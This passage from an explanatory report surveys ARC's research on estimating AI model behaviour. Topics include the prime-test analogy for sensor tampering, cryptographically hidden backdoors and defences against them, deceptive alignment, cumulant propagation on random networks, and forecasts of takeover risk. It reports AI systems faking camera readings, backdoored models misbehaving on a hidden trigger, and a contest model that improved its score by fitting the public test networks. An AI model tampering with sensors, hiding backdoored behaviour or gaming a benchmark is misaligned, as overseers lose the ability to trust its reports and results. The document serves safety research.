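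Below a billion, there are about 50.8 million primes and only 646 Carmichael numbers, which pass the primality test without being prime. Someone who tested random numbers would draw a Carmichael number about once in 1.5 million tries, and might conclude that every number that passes is prime. But suppose an AI system searches for a number that passes and also has some property P, which holds for one prime in 10 million and one Carmichael number in ten. About five primes and 65 Carmichael numbers qualify, so more than 90% of the qualifying numbers are not prime. In Christiano's analogy, passing the test corresponds to a camera showing happy people, primes to people who really are happy, and Carmichael numbers to tampering. A search for actions that look good can therefore strongly favor tampering, even if tampering hardly ever appeared in training.

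The Miller–Rabin test tells these numbers apart by checking intermediate steps of almost the same calculation. If n is an odd prime and does not divide a, then a^(n−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. The test halves the exponent and checks the remainder again, repeating this while the remainder is 1 and the exponent is even. Each remainder is a square root of the one before, modulo n. If n is prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1 (which is the same as n − 1), so finding any other square root of 1 proves that n is not prime.

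| n | Remainders in base 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2^12 leaves 1, 2^6 leaves 12, which is −1 | Passes, as a prime must |
| 341 | 2^340 leaves 1, 2^170 leaves 1, 2^85 leaves 32 | Not prime |
| 561 | 2^560 leaves 1, 2^280 leaves 1, 2^140 leaves 67 | Not prime |

For 341, the unexpected root 32 also reveals the factors. Since 32² − 1 = 31 × 33 is a multiple of 341, the prime factors of 341 must be split between 31 and 33, with 31 dividing the first and 11 the second. For any odd number that is not prime, at least three quarters of bases show that it is not, so its chance of passing with 20 random bases is less than one in a trillion.

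The Miller–Rabin test takes hardly more computation to run than the Fermat test, but it is harder to find. People used the Fermat test long before the 1970s, when they first had a fast test that reliably identified Carmichael numbers as composite. Gradient descent might likewise find a predictor that works like the Fermat test without finding one that works like Miller–Rabin.

Christiano, writing for ARC, uses "tractability of discrimination" to mean the assumption that a developer can efficiently learn to tell good actions from bad ones. The corresponding assumption about explanations is "tractability of explanation".

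In a hard case, a function f would output 1 for more than 10% of its inputs, and the only simple argument for this would rely on a condition φ. This condition would hold for 10% of inputs and always make f output 1, but no fast algorithm could check whether it holds for a given input. In the Fermat test, φ is "n is prime", which fast algorithms can check. Christiano knew of no function that has two clearly distinct mechanisms but no known way to tell them apart.

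He still gave only about a 20% chance that a formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The claim covers every possible circuit, and such claims are usually false. Counterexamples are also hard to recognise until "distinct mechanisms" is defined. And some calculations reveal that a structure exists without showing what it is. For instance, a determinant can show that there is a way to pair off the members of two groups without identifying the pairs.

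A developer also needs a general way to find discriminators. Christiano doubts that any procedure could produce one from a model's code alone, because someone may have deliberately scrambled the code. He asks for a procedure that also receives an explanation of the mechanism and some advice that is no harder to learn than the model was. For the Fermat test, the advice might identify parts of the calculation to randomise. A stronger test, randomised AKS, looks like a promising target because it replaces the number a with an expression a + X and otherwise runs much the same calculation. If a few short instructions could turn the Fermat test into a correct one, that would suggest the better test is about as easy to learn as the Fermat test. Christiano had not found such instructions.

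One commenter argued that a model unable to distinguish the two cases has a capability problem rather than an alignment problem. Christiano replied that the system can still try random actions until one looks good, so it can tamper competently without representing the difference. If the cases cannot be distinguished, debate and amplification may avoid the tampering only by giving up the opaque predictor, which would make them less competitive than systems that use it. Developers would have to rely on something else, such as sensors so redundant that faking their readings is harder than doing the task.

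### One-way functions and obfuscated programs

A one-way function is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate, although nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. ARC considers a model that acts catastrophically when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Searching for dangerous inputs would not find the trigger, but the mechanism could still be easy to describe. The model multiplies two numbers from the input, compares the product with a stored number and behaves differently if they match. A developer with that explanation could train the behaviour away without factoring the number, provided the estimator can work with a class of inputs that nobody can sample.

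Obfuscation could also hide the mechanism. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that if two programs of equal size compute the same function, no efficient observer can tell which one an obfuscated version came from. Most cryptographers believe such obfuscation is possible.

An attacker can hide a backdoor in a model without obfuscating a whole program. A backdoor is a change that makes the model misbehave on inputs the attacker controls. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed how to hide one in a simple kind of network built on random features. The attacker changes only the random numbers that training uses and otherwise trains honestly. Under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can tell the resulting model from a clean one, even with access to the whole network and the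 training data.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when defence against backdoors is possible. In its game, an attacker starts with a function and receives a randomly chosen input, called the trigger. The attacker then changes the function's output on the trigger while leaving it the same on almost all other inputs. The defender sees either the original function with an ordinary random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

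One defence against a backdoor is to train a copy of the suspect function. Suppose the backdoor affects one input in a million, and the defender trains the copy on the function's answers to 10,000 random inputs. There is a 99% chance that none of these answers comes from the backdoor. If the copy matches the original function on 99% of inputs, it will usually disagree with the altered function on the trigger, which reveals the backdoor. This depends on the trigger being random, because an attacker who could choose it would pick an input that such copies get wrong. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues prove that efficient defence is possible whenever efficient learning is possible. For a large model, though, training the copy could take about as much compute as the original run, doubling the total.

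Sometimes a defender can detect a backdoor with much less computation by looking at the model's structure. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the bits of an input and gives an answer at the end of each path. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, at most about one random input in 1,000 follows a path of 20 or more questions. Suppose a backdoor affects fewer than one input in 2^40. If both the original tree and the altered one reached the trigger within 20 questions, at most 40 bits would determine both paths, so their answers would differ on at least one input in 2^40. The altered tree must therefore almost always use an unusually long path for the trigger, which the defender can detect by counting the questions. Christiano and colleagues give decision trees as a natural example of a class for which defence is strictly easier than learning.

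For general circuits, however, no efficient defence works for all circuits of polynomial size if indistinguishability obfuscation exists. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* connects this to a model that behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later, but warns that the results are only as relevant as the analogy is strong. The main difference, according to the personal research notes *backdoors and deceptive alignment*, is that an adversary inserts a backdoor, while training itself produces deceptive alignment. Nobody has shown that ordinary SGD obscures a model's workings the way cryptographic obfuscation does. The hardness result is a bigger problem for a method meant to work in the worst case, or for a customer who distrusts whoever trained the model.

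### What the training record changes

ARC accepts that analysing the finished parameters could be hopeless in the worst case. It proposes following training instead and recording each piece of structure as SGD adds it. If the model learns that a chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, the explanation gains that fact too. A harmful plan that relied on the fact should then show up in the estimate, even if no person knew the chemistry. ARC acknowledges that this is loosely like training a second model that is honest by construction, though developers would probably still deploy the ordinary network for economic reasons.

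In Goldwasser's construction, an observer would have to see how the attacker produced the numbers that enter training to detect the tampering, because the tampered numbers look just as random as honest ones. ARC's explaining algorithm receives the original seed and can follow every calculation made from it, including the attacker's. A developer who falsifies the record defeats this protection.

Christiano makes a related argument about obfuscated circuits. He says finding the plain version of a circuit should be as easy as finding the obfuscated one, so gradient descent could find both. This is convincing when someone writes a plain program and then obfuscates it, because the record of that process includes the plain version. It is less convincing if SGD can build a tangled mechanism directly, through thousands of small changes that never pass through a simpler form, because even a complete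 record of those changes would not contain an easy explanation.

The record also saves compute when an explanation includes a claim that the estimator cannot check. Suppose 1,000 bits of parameters select one of 2^1000 random functions, each of which has 2^30 inputs (about a billion) and outputs 0 or 1. Nearly all the functions average almost exactly 50%, but a training algorithm that picks the one with the highest average will find one that averages roughly 50.057%, about 37 standard deviations above the mean.

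Sampling 1.7 million inputs estimates this average with a typical error of 0.038 percentage points. An estimator that uses only the fact that the function is random starts from 50% and corrects for the inputs it has examined, without assuming that the others resemble them. To reach the same error, it must examine a third of all inputs, or about 360 million, which takes more than 200 times as many runs as sampling. The penalty grows in proportion to the number of bits in the parameters, because more bits allow more selection.

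This is why, according to ARC, checkable explanations would need the extra factor of |θ|. For the model with 10^12 parameters, that factor would raise the compute for an estimate based on 10,000 runs from 2 × 10^19 FLOP to 2 × 10^31 FLOP, as much as 200,000 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. An explaining algorithm that tracks the selection as it happens avoids the extra compute by recording that the average is 37 standard deviations high.

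### Complexity results on finding circuits

Many interpretability researchers look for a circuit in another sense, a part of a network that reproduces some behaviour by itself. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham analysed how the computation needed for many versions of this search grows with the size of an MLP. Many versions are intractable under standard assumptions in complexity theory. Several stay intractable even when some feature of the network or circuit is small, or when an approximate answer is enough.

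A network with 1,000 neurons has 2^1000, or about 10^301, possible sets of neurons, so a researcher looking for the smallest set that preserves an output can't try them all. The problem is harder still if the set must work on every input, because even checking one candidate may be infeasible. With 100 input bits, there are about 10^30 cases to check.

Less ambitious questions can be easy to answer. Suppose the full network gives the right output and a network with every neuron removed does not. A researcher can put the neurons in any order and test whether the first 500 are enough, then test the first 250 if they are or the first 750 if they aren't, and keep halving the range. After about ten tests, this finds a point where adding one neuron restores the output. The neurons up to that point form a working circuit, and the last one added is necessary to it. The circuit may be far larger than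 the smallest one and may contain hundreds of neurons that do nothing useful, but finding it takes about ten tests instead of 10^301.

Unless the standard assumptions are wrong, the hardness results rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to answer these questions for every network. An efficient method must therefore aim for a weaker result or use properties specific to trained networks. The results don't show that trained networks are among the hard cases. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest had shown by 1992 that training is also hard in the worst case, even for networks with just three nodes, yet SGD routinely trains enormous ones. That is a reason not to treat worst-case hardness as decisive, although the success of training does not imply that explaining will succeed too.

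ARC doesn't need to find the smallest circuit, because its explanations may be as large as the model, and its explaining algorithm also has access to the training process. But its conjecture covers every training algorithm, including one that writes a random logic puzzle into a network in a single pass. Deciding whether any input solves the puzzle may take far longer than writing it down. However, the explaining algorithm only has to estimate the average output, and if one input in 2^100 solves the puzzle, an estimate of zero is accurate enough.

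### Spending the budget on the wrong facts

Even when each search is easy, there may be too many things to explain. The language model GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after "Barack". The full reason involves an election and the history behind it, none of which is in the network. Matolcsi calls the pairing of these words an empirical regularity, a fact about the training data that researchers should accept without explaining it further. But they must not also accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", because a deceptive model would fit that description.

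He finds it hard to see where to draw the line. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but nothing that connects them. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better by most ordinary standards. A search rewarded for such improvements might use its compute rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never used. The search could use arbitrarily more compute than training and still not reach the facts relevant to deception.

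Suppose, for illustration, that training takes 10^26 FLOP and gives the model a billion separate facts. Using 10^18 FLOP to find the deeper reason for each fact would take 10^27 FLOP in total, ten times the training run. If only 100,000 facts matter for safety, explaining those would take 10^23 FLOP, or 0.1% of the run. The extra compute then depends almost entirely on whether the search can select the right facts to pursue. Matolcsi calls this capacity allocation, and says ARC had no solution when he left.

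One idea was to work backwards from a catastrophe detector. This meant treating the model and the detector as one system and searching for an explanation of why it so rarely reports a catastrophe, which might direct effort to the relevant parts of the model. According to Matolcsi, nobody had a plan for tracing the signal back through the detector. A slow detector would also make each estimate take more compute, because the time allowed for estimation depends on how long the combined system takes to run. If the detector uses 1,000 times as much compute as the model, each estimate does too, roughly.

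In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi's post, Christiano said that ARC had changed its approach and no longer seemed to need capacity allocation for pure computation. ARC was once willing to treat some logical facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess, as unexplained. He found this worrying because the same reasoning could leave "the model tells the truth" unexplained. ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone. If a chess program is 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent after losing its queen, an estimator should be able to deduce that figure more accurately than playing out games would.

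The estimator in this version is a family, G_m(X | π), where X is the quantity to estimate, π the explanation and m the compute budget. If X is random, π can be empty. For a structured network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single π of roughly that size that helps with typical questions about the network. A very specific question that takes n bits to specify may need another n bits of advice. The explanation describes the structure that training put into the model and leaves out countless unimportant details. The estimator handles those details with more computation, so a larger m gives a more accurate answer. The search for π no longer has to rank every detail by importance, but a developer still has to supply enough compute to reach the required accuracy.

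Facts about the world go into a separate part, which learns them by predicting the data. ARC wants the simplest facts from which the model's behaviour follows. "Obama follows Barack" needs only a few parameters, but "this model always behaves well", taken as a basic fact about the data, is about as complicated as the model itself. A method that favours simple facts should therefore look for the mechanism that produces the good behaviour. In an earlier exchange under the post, a sceptic objected that a preference for simplicity does not reliably get rid of scheming. Deceptive reasoning may need explaining even when explaining it would neither improve performance nor shorten the description. Christiano's new approach answers part of this objection by trying to explain all of the model's computation. He acknowledges that this makes ARC's programme look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty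 to the earlier steps.

ARC treats data separately because gradient descent has optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, whereas nature has not been optimised to do either. It therefore considers learning about nature from samples safe, unless someone has poisoned the data. Suppose inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread of 1 and an unknown centre, which is in fact 0, and a model fails when an input exceeds 3. The model then fails on about 0.135% of inputs. A developer who counts failures in 10,000 inputs will see about 13 or 14, and the resulting estimate of the failure rate will have a typical error of 27%. If the developer instead uses the same inputs to estimate the centre, then calculates the failure rate from the curve, the typical error is about 3%.

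The improvement relies on the bell curve being right far from its centre, where there are few data to check it. If unusual inputs are more common than the curve implies, the calculation can be badly wrong without warning, and rare failures are what developers want to estimate. ARC has spent little time on this part. Christiano concedes that capacity allocation is still a problem here, because someone has to decide which facts about the world to learn. He wants to learn roughly the facts the model uses, and thinks that learning whatever is needed to predict the training loss would capture at least those.

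Some of the model's behaviour also depends on things outside it, such as a calculator, the internet or other agents. Matolcsi worries about explanations that rely on goals. People explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that competent employees are responsible for stocking them, without tracing every delivery. But "a competent AI wants the camera to show a diamond" explains the video equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the picture. Christiano would learn simple facts about tools, such as that a calculator is accurate, and explain the rest of the computation. If the AI builds another AI to do the job, he offers no guarantee that the new one will be aligned.

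### When the developer reuses an old model

ARC's plan requires the explanation to grow from the start of training. Most training compute has typically gone into pretraining, where a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, before anyone trains it for a particular job. The explanation of why it predicts text well would have to be general enough to turn into explanations of whatever the model learns later. Matolcsi finds that daunting. He also raises a simpler, practical problem. A company might tell ARC, once its method is finished, that it no longer trains models from scratch and only continues training a base model from 2024. He thinks ARC would regard this as possibly fatal to the plan and might have to ask the company to train a new model.

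Suppose the base model took 10^26 FLOP to train, each later update takes 5 × 10^24, and explaining a model takes as much compute as training it. Explaining both the base model and the update from the beginning would be a tax of 100%. But if the company has already trained the base model, the unaligned benchmark for its next product is only the update. The safe version has to repeat the base run, explain it, and then train and explain the update, for a total of 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 42 times the benchmark, a tax of 4,100%. Over ten updates, the safe total is 3 × 10^26 FLOP against a benchmark of 5 × 10^25, still a tax of 500%.

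The repeated run also has to produce the same parameters, or the explanation will describe a different model. The company would need the original data in the original order, the random seed, and software that gives identical results. Even small rounding differences between machines could make a long run produce different parameters. If the company cannot reproduce the model exactly, it has to replace the old model with the new one and carry over any later updates.

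Saved copies of the model from different points in training might help, but they may be too far apart. If each training step needs a 10-bit change to the explanation and the company saved a copy only every ten steps, a random search has to find a 100-bit change between copies, which could take 10^30 tries. Gradient-based methods might bridge larger gaps, though nobody has shown how large. A company that builds on someone else's open-weight model may have no earlier copies, so starting again could be its only way to use the method.

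## How far the conjecture has been tested

ARC has tested its ideas mainly on untrained networks with random weights. These networks have no learned structure to explain, so the only question is whether an estimator can match sampling with the same compute. ARC's results for these networks are strong. Its results for trained networks, where the estimator usually needs an explanation of the learned structure, are partial and cover only very small or simple cases.

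### Intersections of random half-spaces

ARC solved its first problem in this programme in 2025. Given k random vectors in n dimensions, the task is to estimate the probability that a random direction lies within 90 degrees of all of them.

The answer is exactly a quarter for two perpendicular vectors. It rises to 100/360, or 27.8%, for vectors 80 degrees apart and falls to 22.2% for vectors 100 degrees apart. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so 2^−k is a good first guess, but a precise estimate must account for many small departures from 90 degrees.

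ARC's algorithm starts with a function that equals 1 everywhere and multiplies it by a function that is 1 on the correct side of the first vector and 0 on the other side. It replaces the product with the closest polynomial of degree at most d, then repeats both steps for each remaining vector. The estimate is the average of the final polynomial, which the algorithm can calculate exactly. If sampling would use 1/ε² random directions in n dimensions, d is the largest whole number for which n^d is at most 1/ε². With 100 dimensions and a million samples, d is 3.

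According to ARC, the algorithm is competitive with sampling both in theory and in practice. It uses no explanation, because the vectors are random and leave nothing to explain. ARC later extended the approach to other averages of random products, such as the probability that a random input satisfies a random logical formula. ARC had no solution for vectors chosen by a learning algorithm.

### How cumulant propagation works

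ARC's most complete result is about MLPs with random weights. Wu and colleagues study networks with L hidden layers of n neurons each. Every layer multiplies its inputs by an n × n grid of weights and then applies an activation function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the n inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator receives the weights of one network and estimates the average of each output over all inputs.

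Sampling follows one input at a time through the network. Cumulant propagation instead carries a summary of the whole distribution from layer to layer. The summary consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are the neurons' means, and second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some maximum order K, in four steps:

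1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has mean 0 and variance 1, and every other cumulant is 0.
2. Multiply by the weights. A neuron's mean is the weighted sum of the means in the previous layer, and similar formulas give the higher cumulants. This step adds no error of its own.
3. Apply the activation function. The algorithm treats the distribution as a bell curve with small corrections and calculates the cumulants that result. This step is approximate.
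4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each hidden layer, multiply by the last grid of weights, and return the means of the outputs.

Suppose two neurons receive independent inputs, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. After ReLU, each has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. A neuron in the next layer takes the first output minus half the second, so its input has a mean of about 0.20 and a variance of 0.341 × (1 + 0.25), or about 0.43. Treating that input as a bell curve with the same mean and variance gives an estimated average of 0.372 after ReLU. The true average is 0.323, so the estimate is 15% too high.

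The error is large because the distribution of a sum of two numbers is not much like a bell curve. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up hundreds of numbers, and by the central limit theorem the distribution of such a sum is close to a bell curve. Tracking higher-order cumulants corrects much of the remaining error.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the general method dates from 2022, and that some newer details are essential to its accuracy. One of these concerns variances. At width 256, the covariance between two neurons in a layer is typically on the order of 1/16. If both neurons have mean 0 and variance 1, ReLU turns a covariance of 1/16 into 0.0159. A quick approximation multiplies the covariance by 1/2 for each neuron, because each is active half the time. This gives 1/16 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.0156, which is only 2% too low. But the same approximation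 turns a neuron's variance of 1 into 0.25 instead of 0.341, which is 27% too low, and this error does not shrink as the network gets wider.

The algorithm therefore calculates variances separately, using an exact formula for a bell curve, and does something similar at higher orders. When K is odd, it also tracks one number that summarises the next order up, such as the average variance when K = 1. Wu and colleagues tested a version without these two adjustments, and its error no longer shrank as the network got wider.

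### Running time and accuracy

For a fixed number of layers, the mean squared error of cumulant propagation shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^K, so a smaller tolerance ε requires a larger K. Wu and colleagues prove that the basic algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε². Sampling has the same bound, because it makes 1/ε² runs that each take about n² operations. A factorised version of the algorithm gives the same answers but stores the highest-order cumulants in compressed form. It takes time of order n/ε² if ε² is no larger than about 1/n².

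The factorised version is therefore faster than sampling by a factor of n, up to a constant. The proofs cover only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, but Wu and colleagues expect they can extend them.

Constant factors matter at a particular width. The table uses the leading terms of Wu and colleagues' operation counts for a network of width 256 with four hidden layers, where one ordinary run takes about 660,000 FLOP. The last two rows are for the factorised version, and the basic version takes about five times as much compute at K = 3 and four times as much at K = 4.

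| Highest order tracked (K) | FLOP | Runs that sampling could make with the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 × 10^6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.8 × 10^8 | 700 |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^10 | 16,000 |
| 4 | 2.1 × 10^12 | 3.2 million |

Wu and colleagues compared the estimates with averages over about 17 billion samples. At width 256 with four hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute. In some cases they reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the FLOP. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard method that spreads samples more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only one to ten. Two other activation functions gave similar results to ReLU.

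The algorithm's advantage over sampling shrinks quickly with depth. With eight hidden layers, sampling was already better at K = 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the algorithm's error grows at most in proportion to (L/n)^K, and their test results roughly fit this. At that rate, doubling the number of layers L would multiply the error by eight at K = 3, while the error of sampling stays the same. A network four times as deep would need four times the width n to keep the same accuracy. At small widths, a higher K can even make the estimate worse. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling for very deep random networks, or for narrow ones when the estimate has to be very precise.

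The method also often takes longer than sampling. It was still faster for networks with two hidden layers, but its relative performance was generally worse than the FLOP counts suggest. The code spends most of its time on a small fraction of the operations, which it performs inefficiently. It also repeats calculations that an efficient program could skip, because many cumulants are equal by symmetry. The published FLOP counts leave out this repeated work, and for the largest calculations at fourth order they include only about 16% of what the code does. Better software could close much of this gap, but the hundredfold reduction in FLOP does not yet save time or money.

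### Rare events

Wu and colleagues also tested the method on rare events, which are ARC's main concern. They replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that this input exceeds 3, which was very small in many of the networks.

One test compared cumulant propagation at K = 3 with sampling that used about the same compute, enough for 5,695 runs. If an event's true probability is one in a million, a set of 5,695 runs will almost always miss it and give an estimate of zero. About one set in 175 will find the event once and give an estimate about 175 times too high. Sampling then has a higher mean squared error than always guessing zero.

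Cumulant propagation calculates the mean, spread and skew of the number that has to exceed 3, and estimates from these how often it will. The method therefore doesn't need to find a case where this happens. For probabilities around two in a million, 100 times smaller than one in 5,695, its typical error was under 30%. It was still more accurate than the alternatives down to about two in 100 million. Below that, no method was much better than guessing zero.

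These probabilities are still far from the 10^−18 in ARC's example of a detector with three conditions. The event in the test is also simple, because it depends on a single number being unusually large. A catastrophe in a trained model might depend on a mechanism that barely affects the mean, spread or skew of any neuron.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk on work with Gabriel Wu, describes an earlier experiment on trained models that gave a less favourable result. The models were language models with one to four layers and up to about a million parameters. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token highest, which had a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use about as much compute as 100,000 runs of the model.

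The best method that used the model's internals split the final activations from each run into two parts and combined each first part with every second part. A thousand runs would give a million combinations, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. The method beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for that change.

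Wu and colleagues did not compare cumulant propagation with importance sampling, so their rare-event results do not show that it beats the best method that works by running the model. Hilton argues for looking inside the model because importance sampling needs inputs that trigger the event. A capable model may recognise artificial inputs as a test, and a cryptographic trigger may be infeasible to find.

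### Training a network with the estimates

Cumulant propagation gives an estimate that varies smoothly with the weights, so a developer can use it instead of sampling to decide how to adjust them. Wu and colleagues tried this by training a small student network to imitate a random teacher network. Both networks had four hidden layers, each 16 neurons wide in the teacher and 8 in the student.

The student was trained for 256 steps with SGD and, separately, for 256 steps with cumulant propagation at K = 2. Each SGD step measured the student's error on 36 random inputs, which took about as much compute as a cumulant propagation step. Both methods worked, but SGD did slightly better.

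Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The guarantees of cumulant propagation apply to random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as soon as training starts. The method's errors also tend to point in the same direction at every step, so they build up, whereas random sampling errors tend to cancel. The experiment shows that a network can be trained without samples, but it does not yet show that this is competitive with SGD, even for a network with a few hundred weights.

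### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, opened a competition for better estimates of the average outputs of random MLPs. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that cumulant propagation breaks down as networks get deeper. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, and as much help from language models as they wanted. ARC strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling altogether.

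The warm-up round used networks with eight layers of width 256. The first prize round, in June and July, increased the depth to 32 layers, and the total prize money rose to more than $150,000, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). Each estimate could use 2.72 × 10^11 FLOP, enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. The reference answers took about 15,000 times as much compute, or roughly a billion runs.

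One contestant's results from that round suggest ARC's expectation may be wrong at this depth. The contestant's best estimator was mainly a sampler, with an exact calculation for the first layer. Its mean squared error was 5.5 × 10^−6 with 4,096 samples and 7 × 10^−7 with 32,768. The best sample-free estimator the contestant tried had an error of about 4.7 × 10^−5, higher than the sampler's even with 4,096 samples. Adding fourth-order cumulants made almost no difference.

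This is weak evidence about what the best method can do. Language models did almost all of the contestant's research and wrote up the figures, with a warning that readers should treat them as unverified. At one stage a model improved its score by fitting the public test networks. To guard against this, AIcrowd planned to rank the finalists on unseen networks, and scheduled the results for 1 October 2026. Because all of the contest's networks are random, it can show whether mechanistic methods work on deep networks but not whether they work on trained ones.

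### A network with one trained layer

In 2025, ARC made its first serious attempt at a trained network, an MLP with one very wide hidden layer. The weights into that layer are random, and SGD trains only the output weights. The task is again to estimate the average output.

ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work for trained networks. In a random network the low-order cumulants are the largest, so the algorithm can drop the rest. But SGD can find weights for which the low-order effects cancel and some high-order effect dominates. The estimator must then include the high-order effects that matter, and in ARC's solution the explanation identifies them.

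A polynomial in the inputs can approximate the network's output (before the last activation function). The explanation consists of the polynomial's coefficients, grouped by degree. With 10 inputs, the degree-three coefficients fill a 10 × 10 × 10 grid of 1,000 numbers. If the hidden layer has a million neurons, SGD trains a million weights, so an explanation of about the same size can easily hold such grids. ARC believes that an algorithm could learn these coefficients while SGD trains the network, in time proportional to the time SGD takes.

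The estimator still has to turn the coefficients into an average by summing an infinite series of combinations of them. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the allowed running time is long enough to approximate the sum by brute force. Otherwise the estimator needs a way to identify which combinations are too small to matter, and ARC was still working on this when it described the project.

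This is the only one of ARC's larger problems in which an explanation grows alongside training, so it comes closest to testing the conjecture. The model being trained is still much simpler than a language model. Its output before the last activation function is a weighted sum of fixed random features, and SGD trains only the weights. In a deep network, SGD also changes the features, and each layer's features depend on those of the layers before it.

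### Trained networks with a few hundred parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of tiny models, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, that ARC trained on simple tasks. The family that ARC has studied longest reads a list of numbers one at a time and must output the position of the second-largest. For ARC, explaining such a model means deducing its accuracy from its weights.

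The smallest model ARC describes has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to pick the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions. Within each region, the model's preference for one answer is a weighted difference of the two numbers. In four of the regions, the model always picks the right answer. In the other two, the weights on the two numbers differ by about one part in 2,048, so the model is wrong only when the numbers are almost equal. The error rate should then be about one in 2π × 2,048, or one in 13,000, which matches ARC's measurement.

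The deduction took a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs for the same precision. It is also a nearly complete explanation by ARC's measure of surprise, which totals about 40 bits. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the amount of selection that went into training.

Checking regions one by one soon becomes impractical, because their number grows exponentially with depth. For a model with 32 parameters that takes three numbers as input, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work, and roughly matched sampling. ARC failed on the next model it studied in detail, which has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time.

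ARC worked out what some of the trained model's 16 neurons do. For example, one tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. ARC used the same idea to build a model by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the trained model's neurons are too densely connected for this kind of analysis, and ARC could not turn what it had learned into a good estimate of that model's accuracy. Readers who took up the problem described more of the model's behaviour, but mostly by observing how its neurons respond to inputs, whereas ARC wants a deduction from the weights.

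Sampling is hard to beat on a model this small. One run takes about 6,000 FLOP, so 10,000 runs take about 6 × 10^7 and measure the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC wrote that it would consider it "a major research breakthrough" to match sampling for most of its larger tiny models. The target was still "surprisingly difficult to achieve" in August 2026, according to the abstract of *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026).

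The failure on the 432-parameter model shows that nobody yet has a general method for finding explanations, even for models that take almost no compute to train, but it does not refute the conjecture. Researchers analysed the finished model largely by hand, whereas ARC plans for an algorithm to follow the training. Methods that rely on averages over many neurons may also work better on a wide network than on one with 16 neurons.

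### What remains untested

ARC compares its programme to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step would be the algorithm that updates the explanation after each step of SGD, and ARC expects it to be much harder.

The conjecture about compute is a claim about the inductive step. For a random network, the training algorithm only draws random numbers and the explaining algorithm has nothing to do, so comparing their running times is meaningless. A real test would train networks of several sizes, run an explaining algorithm alongside each, check that the resulting estimates match sampling, and compare the compute used for explaining and for training. ARC has not published such a comparison for any network.

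The trend across network sizes would matter more than the result at any one size. Suppose that explaining a network with 1,000 parameters took as much compute as training it, and this ratio rose tenfold with every thousandfold increase in parameters. Explaining a model with 10^12 parameters would then take 1,000 times as much compute as training it. Researchers would see little sign of this in small experiments unless those experiments covered a wide range of sizes.

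### Forecasts

When Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026, he gave less than even odds that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. He also gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. These goals include finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, making the method work for models trained on real-world data, and answering questions about a model's behaviour that sampling cannot answer. The second estimate is lower than the first partly because ARC would have to achieve all of these goals before that deadline. He estimated that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

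Matolcsi put ARC's chances near zero in 2025. ARC obtained most of the results described here after he left. These results are a reason to be more optimistic than Matolcsi about estimating what random networks do, but they are much less relevant to his objections about trained networks, such as the problem of capacity allocation.

Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months of his forecast, or by August 2027.

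## What safety methods cost in current practice

Developers already use safety methods that are far less ambitious than ARC's, and they have published how much compute several of them use. Some of the figures below are shares of training compute and others are shares of the compute used to run a model, so they can't be directly added or compared.

### Training on human feedback

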